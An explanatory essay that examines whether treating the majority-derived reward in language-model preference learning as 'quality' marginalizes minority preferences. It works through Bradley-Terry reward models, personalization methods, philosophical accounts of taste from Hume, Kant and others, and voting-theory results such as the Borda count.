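# Whether treating majority judgments as shared quality marginalizes minority preferences

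## How preference learning separates a shared score from individual taste

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people favour from their choices. Its best-known use is in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and train the model to produce more responses like the ones people picked. Because people disagree, many researchers split each person's choices into a score shared by the whole population and a personal departure from it. They often call the shared score "quality" and the departure "taste" or "preference".

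Calling the shared score "quality" and individual differences "taste" implies that a judge can be mistaken about quality, whereas two people can differ in taste without either being mistaken. If the shared score measures quality, someone who disagrees with it has either missed something or is following a personal taste. If it only records what most people chose, that person may just belong to a smaller group. Whether the names are justified, and what happens to the smaller group when a system relies on this distinction, depends first on how the shared score is separated from individual taste.

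### From choices to a reward

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) motivates a preference dataset covering five countries with the example of a user who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". One possible reply affirms the user's religious beliefs ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), and another is secular ("Remember that healing takes time"). Neither contains a factual error, and sincere people could want either.

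A rater is a person who compares or scores a model's responses. When a rater picks the secular reply, the two replies to the prompt and the record of the choice make up a preference pair. Developers collect many such pairs and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a number, the reward, that predicts which response people will choose. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

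P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the secular reply has a reward of 1.4 and the religious reply a reward of 1.0. The gap is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the model predicts that people will choose the secular reply about 60% of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards would not change it. A high reward therefore means that people would tend to choose the response over those with lower rewards, not necessarily that the response is good.

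Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible under this formula. The formula doesn't include who made each choice. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), the standard practice is to assume that people's preferences are alike and merge their answers by majority vote or a similar rule before fitting the model. Other developers keep every choice and pool them. The population reward is the score learned by fitting all raters' choices together.

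Pooling preferences is reasonable when people mostly agree. When they don't, it amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population average, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose, in the paper's example, that 51% of people prefer one response to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that always gives the more popular response disappoints 49% of users every time, while one that alternates in proportion to the votes disappoints everyone about half the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. If one user wants a formal reply and another wants a casual one, their choices cancel out, and the reward model gives both replies nearly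 equal rewards, which makes it useless to either user.

### Adding a personal term

The obvious repair is to give each user a reward of their own while keeping what users have in common. A particularly clear version is Reward Basis Decomposition, which Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed for studying what reward models have learned. A language model first converts each prompt x and response y into a long list of numbers, e(x, y). Training then finds a small set of directions in that space, collected in a matrix V, which serve as candidate criteria for judging responses. Each user u has a set of weights w_u on those criteria, and the user's reward is

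r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u, with w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The shared weights w̄ measure how much the population as a whole cares about each criterion, and δ_u measures how far user u's weights depart from them. Multiplying out gives the user's reward r_u as the population reward plus that user's deviation. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves every user with only the population reward.

A small invented case shows the effect. Let there be two criteria, "acknowledges the grief" and "uses religious language". Both replies score 1 on the first criterion; on religious language the religious reply scores 1 and the secular reply 0. With shared weights w̄ = (1.4, −0.4), the rewards are the 1.4 and 1.0 of the earlier calculation, and the model gives the religious reply a 40% chance. Now take a religious user whose deviation is δ_u = (0, 1.4). Her own weights are (1.4, 1.0), the religious reply rises to 2.4, and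 the predicted chance that she picks it is σ(1.0), about 73%. (Real criteria come without such tidy labels. As Eldagla and colleagues note, many different sets of directions fit the data equally well, so no single column of V has a fixed meaning.)

Her weight on religious language is positive where the population's is negative, which not every method permits. An earlier technique, Low-Rank Reward Modeling, requires weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, so with a single criterion it cannot represent one user who likes what another dislikes. This restriction would do little harm if people agreed on which direction is better and differed only in how much they cared. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Differences in how much people cared were enough to explain how they varied in judging faces,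 but not artworks. On the range from abstract to figurative art, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population, so the average gets the direction of their preference wrong. The share was much smaller when a different sample of raters judged the same artworks, so the 28% describes one group of raters and not judgments of art in general.

A deviation in this sense is whatever the shared score leaves unexplained, and it can have several sources. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) splits the scores of simulated users into an effect shared by all of them and deviations tied to the user's profile, the session and the individual question. In one set of simulated users, differences between profiles accounted for 31.7% of the variation, and shifts between questions within a session accounted for 48.3%. Part of those shifts occurred because the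 automated judge's choices changed with the display order. So even in a simulation, much of the deviation from the shared score does not reflect a stable trait of the person.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), three people label each item, the majority label is the consensus, and any label that differs from it is a deviation. On items with a majority, the consensus matched an individual's own label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness. A deviation in this sense is a single event, whereas in Reward Basis Decomposition it is a lasting difference in weights, which a person can have while voting with the majority on most pairs. The second meaning is the relevant one for someone who wants religious consolation, since she may agree with everyone else about recipes and spelling.

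### Inferring a profile from a few choices

A system has to estimate a user's deviation from the shared score before it can use it, usually from very little data. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, held 5.7 conversations on average. The estimate is a user profile, a written or numerical description of one person's preferences that the system infers from a few choices and uses to adjust the reward.

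A numerical profile is a set of weights. Barreto and colleagues learn the general criteria from many raters, freeze them, and fit only the new user's weights, which leaves few numbers to estimate. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a test of this approach on 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned a volunteer's profile from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an ordinary answer from GPT-4o and a version adapted to that profile. Volunteers chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. That is encouraging given how few choices the system learned from, though the sample was small.

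Written profiles take a different route. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, typically work from 5 to 15 preference pairs per user, in the following steps:

1. A language model looks at a past pair, guesses which response the user preferred, and gives a reason. It knows nothing about the user yet, so the reason is speculation.
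2. The method discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It repeats the exercise on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts other choices by the same user, held back for this purpose.
3. The language model turns the surviving reasons into a short description of the user, a persona.
4. With the persona in view, the method selects the past choices that work best as examples for predicting new ones.

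A choice does not reveal the reason for it, a problem Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. Someone who picks the religious reply may share the faith or may just find that reply warmer. Checking against held-back choices helps only if those choices happen to separate the two explanations. The researchers also compared personas with PRISM participants' written descriptions of what they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest model, an automated judge found a strong match for 56.1% of personas, compared with 46–47% when personas were paired with random participants. The personas therefore contain some information about the participants they describe, but not much.

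Scarce data is also why most methods rely on shrinkage, which pulls a person's estimate towards the population average when there is little data on them. Eldagla and colleagues do this by penalizing large deviations from the average. They found that the fitted deviations did not reliably improve predictions in two real datasets. A user with no recorded choices gets only the population reward.

A system learning individual taste has a mathematical reason to look first at choices that depart from the population reward. When a model fits δ_u by the Bradley-Terry formula, each choice's pull on the reward gap equals the probability the model had given to the other response. Suppose the population reward gives response A a 95% chance. A user who picks A exerts a pull of 0.05, and one who picks B exerts a pull of 0.95, nineteen times as much. Agreement with a near-unanimous majority therefore gives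 the system almost no information about the individual. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) bases its method on this idea, comparing each user with others and summarizing the differences as instructions for the language model. But a careless click on B also has nineteen times the pull of a considered click on A, so a departure may indicate a preference but isn't enough to establish one.

Some readers can also prefer a response that most people rejected. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe a person who would prefer the chosen response in a pair, and then one who would prefer the rejected response. In their example about taking brownies to a cake sale, most users prefer a direct answer, but a practical user might favour the rejected answer because it also explains the packaging. According to an automated judge, the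 best model's personas fitted the intended response 91% of the time. Three doctoral students rated 80 personas and found those for rejected responses about as plausible as those for chosen responses, but likely to describe fewer people.

This shows that a response can lose a vote and still have an understandable appeal. It does not show that any actual rater had the reason the model supplied, since a fluent model can invent a plausible reason to like many things. Balepur and colleagues also screened out harmful and inaccurate rejected responses, using safety labels in one dataset and a minimum of ten upvotes in another, drawn from Reddit. With the upvote rule, they used another measure of popularity to decide which unpopular answers were good enough to count.

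### Calling the average "quality"

So far, the split is only a way to organize the calculation. Eldagla and colleagues call the shared part a "population" term, which doesn't imply merit. Research on images shows that the same mathematics can be described in different terms.

*GC360IQ* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) studied 360-degree panoramas stitched from several camera views. Thirty people wearing headsets rated 100 panoramas from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The researchers trained a model to predict each image's average rating and called its output "generic quality". They then used the same shared-plus-deviation split, writing each person's score as the generic prediction plus a residual estimated from up to 20 of that person's ratings. They called the numbers that determine the residual a "preference embedding". For a new person with no ratings, the prediction is just the generic quality.

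An average score can hide disagreement. Image 75 had a mean score of exactly 3.00, but nine people gave it a 2 and nine gave it a 4, so none of those eighteen people gave it its "generic quality" score of 3. Zhou and Wang object to treating observers as a homogeneous group, and they show that the residuals contain more structure than chance would produce. Part of that structure is people's general tendency to score high or low, and part is their sensitivity to particular faults, such as visible jumps in brightness. Adapting the prediction to individuals helped most for the people furthest from the average.

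Preference learning has separated a shared score from individual taste for at least a decade. *Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2016), a survey of methods for scoring photographs, has a section headed "From Generic Aesthetics to User-specific Taste", which describes a person's departure from the average as "individual aesthetic bias". Papers on language models draw the line in different ways. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) separates "general quality" from whether a response meets a particular user's requirements, but does not define general quality as whatever most people choose. Ryan and colleagues come closer to doing so. They build their test set by keeping only pairs on which five automated judges disagree strongly, and they call this step a "Quality/Consensus Filter".

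How much it matters that the shared score is called "quality" surely depends on the case. A visible seam in a panorama is a defect that a viewer can miss, so "quality" refers to something there. It is much harder to identify anything that a person who wants religious consolation has missed.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that this naming harms people in the minority can be put as an argument:

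1. Quality is not simply what most people like. Most raters could prefer the secular reply without its being the better one.
2. The population reward reflects what most raters chose.
3. Some deviations are legitimate, meaning that a system has reason to respect them. The religious user's wish for religious consolation is a candidate.
4. Calling the shared score quality makes systems discount such deviations, by treating them as errors or as matters of lesser importance.
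5. Discounting them marginalizes the people who have them, which means that it places their group at a lasting disadvantage, beyond the loss of a single vote.

If all five premises hold, treating majority judgments as shared quality marginalizes people with minority preferences. But a person can accept some of the premises without the rest. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that the population reward differs from quality. The reward could still be good evidence of quality, as the average of many careful judgments sometimes is. Premise 3 needs conditions, because a user may also prefer a flattering falsehood, and the argument would prove too much if the system had to accommodate every preference that departs from the majority's.

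Premise 4 holds only if calling the average "quality" changes what developers collect, train on or reward. The panorama study fits this premise poorly, because Zhou and Wang call the average quality but then restore what it leaves out. Premise 5 depends on what the system does after its first reply. If a religious user receives the secular reply, mentions her faith and gets a fitting answer, she has lost a few seconds. She loses much more if the system treats her request as a drop in quality and steers her back each time.

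## What distinguishes quality from taste

The argument's first premise is that quality is not simply what most people like. This is easy to accept for arithmetic but harder for a poem, partly because "better" has several meanings. Someone who calls one response better than another can mean that it is more correct, that it suits the user's purpose better, or that more people like it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What is 30°C in Fahrenheit?" One reply is "86°F." The other is "About 90°F, so pack light clothes and a hat." The first is more correct, but suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer the second. Which reply suits the user better depends on why they are asking. A traveller packing a suitcase loses nothing by the four-degree error and gains some advice, so the second reply suits her better even though it is less correct. A student who needs the figure for a lab report is better served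 by the first. The raters can't allow for this difference because the prompt doesn't say what the figure is for.

A rater who thinks that 90 is the exact figure, or that it will do for the lab report, is mistaken, however many people agree with her. But a rater who just likes the terse reply is not mistaken for being one of the 30. She would be mistaken if she thought that most people shared her preference, but that error is about other people, not the reply. If quality is merit that a judge can be wrong about, it clearly includes correctness and fitness for a given purpose. When two replies are both accurate and both do the job, it is less clear whether one can still be better in a way that a judge could miss. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with art.

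### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from the view that all sentiment is right. An opinion can be wrong about the facts, but a feeling "has a reference to nothing beyond itself", so a thousand people can feel differently about a poem and all be right. Hume thinks people abandon this view once two works differ greatly in quality. Nobody takes seriously a reader who considers John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, Milton's equal.

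Hume's own answer is that beauty is a feeling, but people can still be wrong about it. Nature has fitted certain features of objects to produce the feeling, and a person can fail to have it because she missed those features. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste the wine in a large cask. Both praise it, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People ridicule them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the two men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

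For most works there is no key to find, so Hume describes the kind of person whose judgement deserves trust. A true judge has five marks:

- **Delicacy.** She notices every ingredient of a work, including the faint ones.
- **Practice.** She knows the art form and has gone over the particular work more than once, since a first reading is hurried and confused.
- **Comparison.** She has met enough works to know what excellence looks like. Someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting.
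- **Freedom from prejudice.** She sets aside friendship, rivalry and the habits of her own country, and puts herself in the position of the audience the work was made for.
- **Good sense.** She grasps how the parts fit together and how well they serve the work's end, which is to persuade in oratory, to instruct in history and to please in poetry.

Hume thinks a good critic needs good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Most people, in his view, lack at least one of these, and he makes "the joint verdict" of the few who have them all the standard of taste, rather than the opinion of the majority. He still gives wide agreement some weight if it lasts. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased readers in Paris and London, long after fashion or rivalry could explain his appeal.

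Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle, since he seems to define good art by the approval of true judges and true judges by their ability to recognize good art. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume can identify good art without relying on the judges' verdict. Hume also insists that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

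Hume limits his standard of taste by allowing two sources of variation in which neither side is to blame. The first is temperament. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person enjoys concision where another enjoys a copious style. Hume calls these preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says that no standard can decide between them. A critic goes wrong only by approving one style and condemning all the rest. The second source is the manners and opinions of an age and country. Audiences like characters who live as they do, so comedy does not transfer easily to other periods and places. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes blameless differences, not because the judges converge. If that is right, averaging the judges' scores would discard part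 of the standard.

Hume thinks readers should make allowance for odd customs, but that a poem is worse if it presents cruelty without disapproval. He does not count a poet's religious beliefs as a fault unless they become bigotry. Yet he calls the Qur'an a "wild and absurd performance" in the same essay that requires critics to be free from prejudice, so a reader can accept his five marks of a good critic and still doubt that he had them all.

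### Kant's demand for agreement

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguishes pleasure in the agreeable from pleasure in the beautiful. Someone who calls a wine agreeable will accept the correction "agreeable to me". One person likes wind instruments and another likes strings, and Kant thinks it would be folly to call either wrong. But he finds it ridiculous to say that a building is beautiful "for me", because anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone else take pleasure in it.

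Kant allows such a large demand to rest on a feeling because he distinguishes two kinds of pleasure. Pleasure in the agreeable depends on people's inclinations, which differ. Pleasure in the beautiful is disinterested, meaning that it does not depend on wanting anything from the object. He argues that a person who can find no private condition behind her pleasure must suppose that it rests on something she can assume everyone shares. Kant identifies this as the harmonious "free play" of imagination and understanding, the mental powers that all human beings use in knowing anything.

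The demand for agreement is not a forecast of what other people will like, and Kant denies that its validity rests on "a collection of votes". He describes a young poet who still believes his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends dislike it. He may later change his mind, but only because practice has sharpened his own judgement. If a hundred people praise a building that someone does not find beautiful, their praise may give her reason to doubt herself, but it cannot prove her wrong. Kant restricts this to beauty, and accepts that on a question of fact, what many people have seen can be sufficient proof.

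Agreement also doesn't make the agreeable beautiful. Kant describes a host who knows how to please all his guests. People say he has taste, but his rules are only generalizations about what guests tend to enjoy. The population reward is much like the host's knowledge. Even if it predicted every choice perfectly, it might still reflect only what people find agreeable.

Kant's account of beauty applies to only a small part of what chatbots do. Someone who asks for a summary or for consolation wants something from the reply, so her pleasure in it is hardly the disinterested pleasure that Kant requires for a judgement of beauty. Fitness for a purpose belongs more naturally with what Kant calls the good, which people judge using a concept and can therefore argue about with reasons. Kant also concedes that people often mistake a private liking for a judgement of beauty, so they can sincerely demand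 that others agree and be wrong to do so.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Both philosophers leave room for differences in which nobody is wrong, but it is puzzling how such a difference could be a real disagreement. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines the puzzling case as one where a person believes a proposition, another person believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity believes that he isn't. Both know the paintings and have thought about them. A short proof seems to show that one of them must be at fault:

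1. Suppose that Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
2. Suppose that he is not better. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue, so in either case one of them is mistaken.

Kölbel argues that believing Matisse is better is different from believing that one prefers Matisse. If Olivia meant only that she prefers Matisse, and Felicity only that she doesn't, both would be right, but they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Kölbel gives the example of a man who believes on Monday that Matisse is better and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, the man thinks that Monday's belief about Matisse was false but the one about his own preference was true. He could not consistently think so if the two beliefs had the same content. Kölbel says that the same kind of problem arises if "better" means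 "better by the standard of my group" or "by the standard of my society's recognized experts".

Applied to preference data, the most direct argument for the first premise is that people can make sense of the claim that the majority chose the worse reply. Suppose that over a year the raters notice that the replies they used to choose were flattery, and they say they had been wrong about them. If "the better reply" just meant the one most raters prefer, they would have been right at the time, and a dissenter who said that the majority had chosen the worse reply would be contradicting herself. People make such claims all the time and others understand them, so "better" does not mean "preferred by the majority", even if the better reply usually wins.

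Kölbel proposes that truth is relative to a perspective, so a person is mistaken only if she believes something untrue from her own. Perspectives can differ about whether sardines are tasty or whether Matisse is better, but they must all give the same answer about how many chairs are in a room.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, argues that making truth relative is not enough to ensure disagreement. Suppose Abe accepts that apples are delicious and Ben rejects it. If each view is judged only by its holder's taste, both can be accurate, and Abe and Ben disagree no more than two people do when one says at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting and the other denies at 3 p.m. that Joe is sitting. MacFarlane therefore measures accuracy by the taste of whoever is assessing the claim. Ben is then wrong by Abe's taste, Abe is wrong by Ben's, and no one's taste makes both right. The same rule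 applies when someone changes his mind. In an example from *Relativism* (2011), Joe loves a vegemite sandwich and calls it tasty. If he later comes to hate the taste, he can rightly count his earlier belief as wrong.

This preserves the disagreement, but it has the drawback that no assessor can say that Abe and Ben are both accurate. It also leaves unexplained why people don't just say "delicious to me" and avoid the argument. MacFarlane suggests that people have an interest in sharing tastes with those around them, and that the discomfort of a dispute pushes them towards shared tastes.

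Calling the shared score "quality" and the deviation from it "taste" treats the two sides of such a dispute differently. If most raters prefer the secular consolation, developers who use these names read the majority's choices as a judgement about the reply, but the religious user's choice as information about her. She may have meant that the secular reply was cold, which is also a judgement about the reply and could be right.

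### Value as the response of suitable judges

Some philosophers hold that value depends on people's responses but not on a majority vote. *Response-Dependence Theories*, an encyclopedia article, credits Mark Johnston with introducing the term "response-dependent" in 1989 and illustrates it with the claim that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Redness then depends on how things look to people, but someone who sees an object in bad light can still get its colour wrong. In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis applies the same pattern to value. Roughly, values are the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This raises questions that Lewis lists, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

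In a dataset of preference pairs, "we" are by default the people a company recruited, the conditions are those of the labelling session, and valuing means clicking on one of two replies. Few people would call these conditions ideal. Lewis's definition concerns what people would value under better conditions, so a defender of it can treat the clicks only as evidence of that.

People's responses may differ even under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this nonconvergence and describes it as a recurring problem for theories of this kind. Suppose that religious and secular raters still respond differently to the two consolations when they have all the time and information they could want. A theorist could say that neither reply is better, or that each is better for one group. She could also restrict "we" to people who agree, but then the standard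 would be shared only because she had excluded the dissenters.

### Bourdieu's objection

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that societies have always chosen their "suitable judges" by class. His book *Distinction* (1979) draws on surveys of more than 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. University teachers and artists tended to prefer Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers tended to prefer Strauss's *Blue Danube*. Respondents with more education were more likely to say that cabbages could make a beautiful photograph.

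Bourdieu argues that people learn at home and at school to look at things with detachment, if their families have enough money and leisure not to ask what a thing is for. Others then mistake the result of this upbringing for natural discernment and use it to rank people. On this account, Kant's disinterested pleasure is the habit of a comfortable class, and Hume's practice and comparison depend on leisure.

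One reply to Bourdieu is that the origin of a judgement does not settle whether it is right. Schooling also affects who can do long division, but that doesn't make long division a class prejudice. A woman may start listening to Bach because her parents did, and then hear qualities that are really in the music. Hume's criteria for a good judge can also support Bourdieu's criticism of particular judges, since they require freedom from prejudice, and someone who scorns a waltz because of the people who dance to it is prejudiced.

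I think these replies succeed in defending the possibility of a standard.

Judges may agree because they perceive quality or because they share a taste, so agreement alone does not vindicate a particular panel. Anyone can check a long division without knowing the judges' backgrounds. When judges agree about Bach, trained ears and a shared upbringing would explain their agreement equally well, unless someone finds independent evidence of what they claim to hear. In Hume's story of the wine tasters, that evidence was a key on a leather thong at the bottom of the cask, which confirmed that they had tasted iron and leather. The same doubt applies to raters outside an elite. If most of them come from one background, their agreement may reflect that background.

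### Three tests and four cases

These arguments suggest three tests for deciding whether a difference between two responses is one of quality or of taste:

- **The mistake test.** Could a judge be wrong to prefer one of them, for some reason other than being outnumbered?
- **The survival test.** Would the disagreement survive if both sides had full information and took care?
- **The goal test.** Is one response better only relative to a goal, and if so, whose?

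| Case | Could a judge be mistaken? | Would disagreement survive information and care? | Is the merit relative to a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | Yes | No | No |
| Long or short answer | Yes, given a goal | Yes, if goals or styles differ | Yes |
| Comic poem | About wordplay and metre; less clearly about funniness | Often | Yes, but it depends on whom the poem should amuse |
| Religious or secular consolation | Yes, about what will comfort a given person | Yes | Yes |

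A reply that gives 17 × 24 as 398 is wrong, because the product is 408. Raters might prefer it for its confident explanation, but checking the multiplication would settle the disagreement, and 398 is wrong whatever the goal. The error is a matter of quality by all three tests.

Whether a long answer is better than a short one depends on what the user needs it for. A person learning a subject may need the steps, while someone in the middle of a repair needs one instruction. Given the goal, a rater can be mistaken about which answer is better. She might pick the long one because it looks thorough, without noticing that it repeats itself. When both answers serve the goal equally well, choosing between them reflects only a preference for a concise or copious style, which Hume called innocent.

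A reader of a comic poem can miss a pun or a line with faulty meter, and someone can point it out to her, though she still may not laugh. Experiments can show how far expert and lay readers agree about poems, but a reader who understands every joke and still finds the poem dull has not obviously missed anything. The goal test doesn't settle whether she has, because the poem's goal is to amuse, and people differ in what amuses them.

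Religious and secular people could discuss the two consolations carefully and still prefer different ones, so by the survival test, which reply is better in general is a matter of taste. By the goal test, the difference can be one of quality if the goal is to comfort one particular person. A grieving user who has mentioned her faith may find strength only in the religious reply. A rater who thinks the secular reply will comfort her more is then mistaken, even if most raters agree with him.

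The mistake test and the survival test can also conflict. The religious reply in the example only wishes that the user's faith will bring her strength, but a different reply might promise that she will see the dead person again. Either believers or sceptics are mistaken about that, yet centuries of careful argument have not ended the disagreement. A lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that there is no right answer. A disagreement can also disappear without anyone having been mistaken, as when students learn to laugh at the same jokes as their teacher.

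Another weakness of the survival test is that someone has to decide what counts as full information and care. Attending religious services for a year would give a secular rater information about religious consolation, but it might also change what she finds consoling. If it did, her new preference would not show that her old one was an error.

For these reasons, the survival test works better as evidence of quality than as a definition of it. The mistake test is closer to what "quality" means, but it often has no answer until someone specifies the goal. It makes sense to ask what the response is for and whom it should serve before asking whether a judge could be wrong about how well it does that.

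### Where consensus could be quality

Correctness and fitness for one user's purpose are both different from consensus. The product of 17 and 24 would still be 408 if every rater chose 398, and raters may not know or share that user's purpose.

The exception is when the purpose is to please many people at once. Someone choosing music for a waiting room succeeds if most of the people waiting like it. A person who dislikes the music isn't mistaken to dislike it, but she is mistaken if she says it failed to please most people there. The relevant merit in this case is being widely liked, which a vote can measure directly.

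Artistic merit is the disputed case. Hume would identify it with the joint verdict of true judges, and a response-dependent theory could identify it with what people would value under ideal conditions, at least where they converge. Kant would reject both accounts because he thinks no agreement among other people can prove that a thing is beautiful. None of these views identifies merit with the choices of whoever happened to take part.

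The first premise therefore holds for correctness, fitness to an individual's purpose, and artistic merit on any of these accounts. It fails only where the aim is to please a crowd. A chatbot consoling one person is not trying to please a crowd, so the secular reply is not better for her just because most raters prefer it.

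## What the population reward measures when people disagree

The argument's second premise is that the population reward reflects what most raters chose. This is roughly right, but the reward also depends on how strongly people feel, who the raters are, and which other replies they had to compare.

### A mild majority and an intense minority

Suppose, in an invented example, that 80% of raters prefer the secular reply to the grieving user and 20% prefer the religious one. The secular raters don't mind much either way, and the secular reply is worth only 0.5 more to them. To the religious raters, the religious reply is worth 3 more. These numbers are gaps in utility, meaning how much a person values each reply. Suppose also that each rater chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with her own utilities in place of the rewards. A secular rater then picks the secular reply σ(0.5), or 62%, of the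 time, and a religious rater picks it σ(−3), or 5%, of the time. The pooled probability of choosing the secular reply is

0.8·σ(0.5) + 0.2·σ(−3) ≈ 0.507

A reward model fitted to these choices gives the secular reply a reward about 0.03 higher than the religious reply. But the average utility gap is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which favours the religious reply.

The two rankings differ because the logistic function flattens out. A rater with no preference would pick each reply half the time, so a rater's influence on the pooled probability depends on how far her own probability is from one half. That distance is 0.45 for a religious rater and 0.12 for a secular one. The religious rater's preference is six times as strong, but she has less than four times the influence. Her influence is also capped, so if the religious reply were worth 30 more to her instead of 3, the pooled probability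 would fall only to 0.498.

Now suppose the company recruits equal numbers of secular and religious raters, with each group's preferences the same as before. The pooled probability becomes 0.5·σ(0.5) + 0.5·σ(−3) ≈ 0.335, so the religious reply wins. A developer who calls the reward "quality" would have to accept that the religious reply became better because the company hired different people, even though the reply itself didn't change.

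The secular reply can even lose when most raters prefer it. If 75% of raters are secular and 25% are religious, the pooled probability of choosing the secular reply is 0.479, because the secular raters' preference is so weak that they pick the religious reply 38% of the time. So even with two replies, the reward follows the majority of choices, which may differ from what most raters prefer.

The example is somewhat contrived, because with these utilities the reward and the average disagree only when secular raters make up between about 79% and 86% of the sample. It also assumes that utilities are comparable between people. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 means only that someone picks the same reply 95% of the time. A person may reliably pick the reply without a spelling mistake but hardly care about the mistake.

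The stakes are easier to compare in a hypothetical case from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using feedback from its mostly high-income customers. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little convenience, while some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

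### The Borda count

With more than two replies, each reply's reward depends on how it does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting score. Here, a reply's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another reply. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly selected pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any number.

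Suppose 100 raters compare the secular reply, the religious reply and an open reply that asks the user what gives her strength. In this second invented example, each rater always chooses according to her ranking:

- 55 raters rank them secular, open, religious.
- 25 raters rank them open, religious, secular.
- 20 raters rank them religious, open, secular.

| Reply | Preferred to secular | Preferred to open | Preferred to religious | Average |
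|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Open | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| Religious | 45% | 20% | – | 32.5% |

The open reply gets the highest reward, although 55 of the 100 raters like the secular reply best. The fitted model predicts that about 55% of people would choose the open reply over the secular one, but 55% actually chose the secular one. A single number for each reply can't reproduce all three comparisons, so the fit is a compromise that misses each by about ten percentage points.

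Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the actual one. If the model predicted too few wins for the open reply, raising that reply's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply with the higher actual win rate must get the higher reward.

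Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours a reply that many people find acceptable over one with a narrow majority behind it, so "the majority's view" is too simple a description of the population reward. This may be a good way to choose a reply for a mixed audience, but critics of the Borda count object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

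The description is more accurate when developers first merge the raters' answers by majority vote. Each pair of replies then has a single winner, and the reward model learns to rank replies by how many pairs they win (the Copeland rule). In the example, the secular reply ranks first because it wins both of its pairs by 55 to 45. The same 100 people can produce a different "best" reply depending on whether developers merge their votes or keep every choice.

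The result also depends on which replies people compare. Without the religious reply, the secular reply beats the open one by 55 to 45. Adding the religious reply puts the open one ahead, even though no rater has changed her mind between the secular and open replies. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then calculated the Borda ranking while varying how often each answer appeared as an alternative. The ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136 of them. These calculations used survey answers, not comparisons of chatbot replies, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to invented examples.

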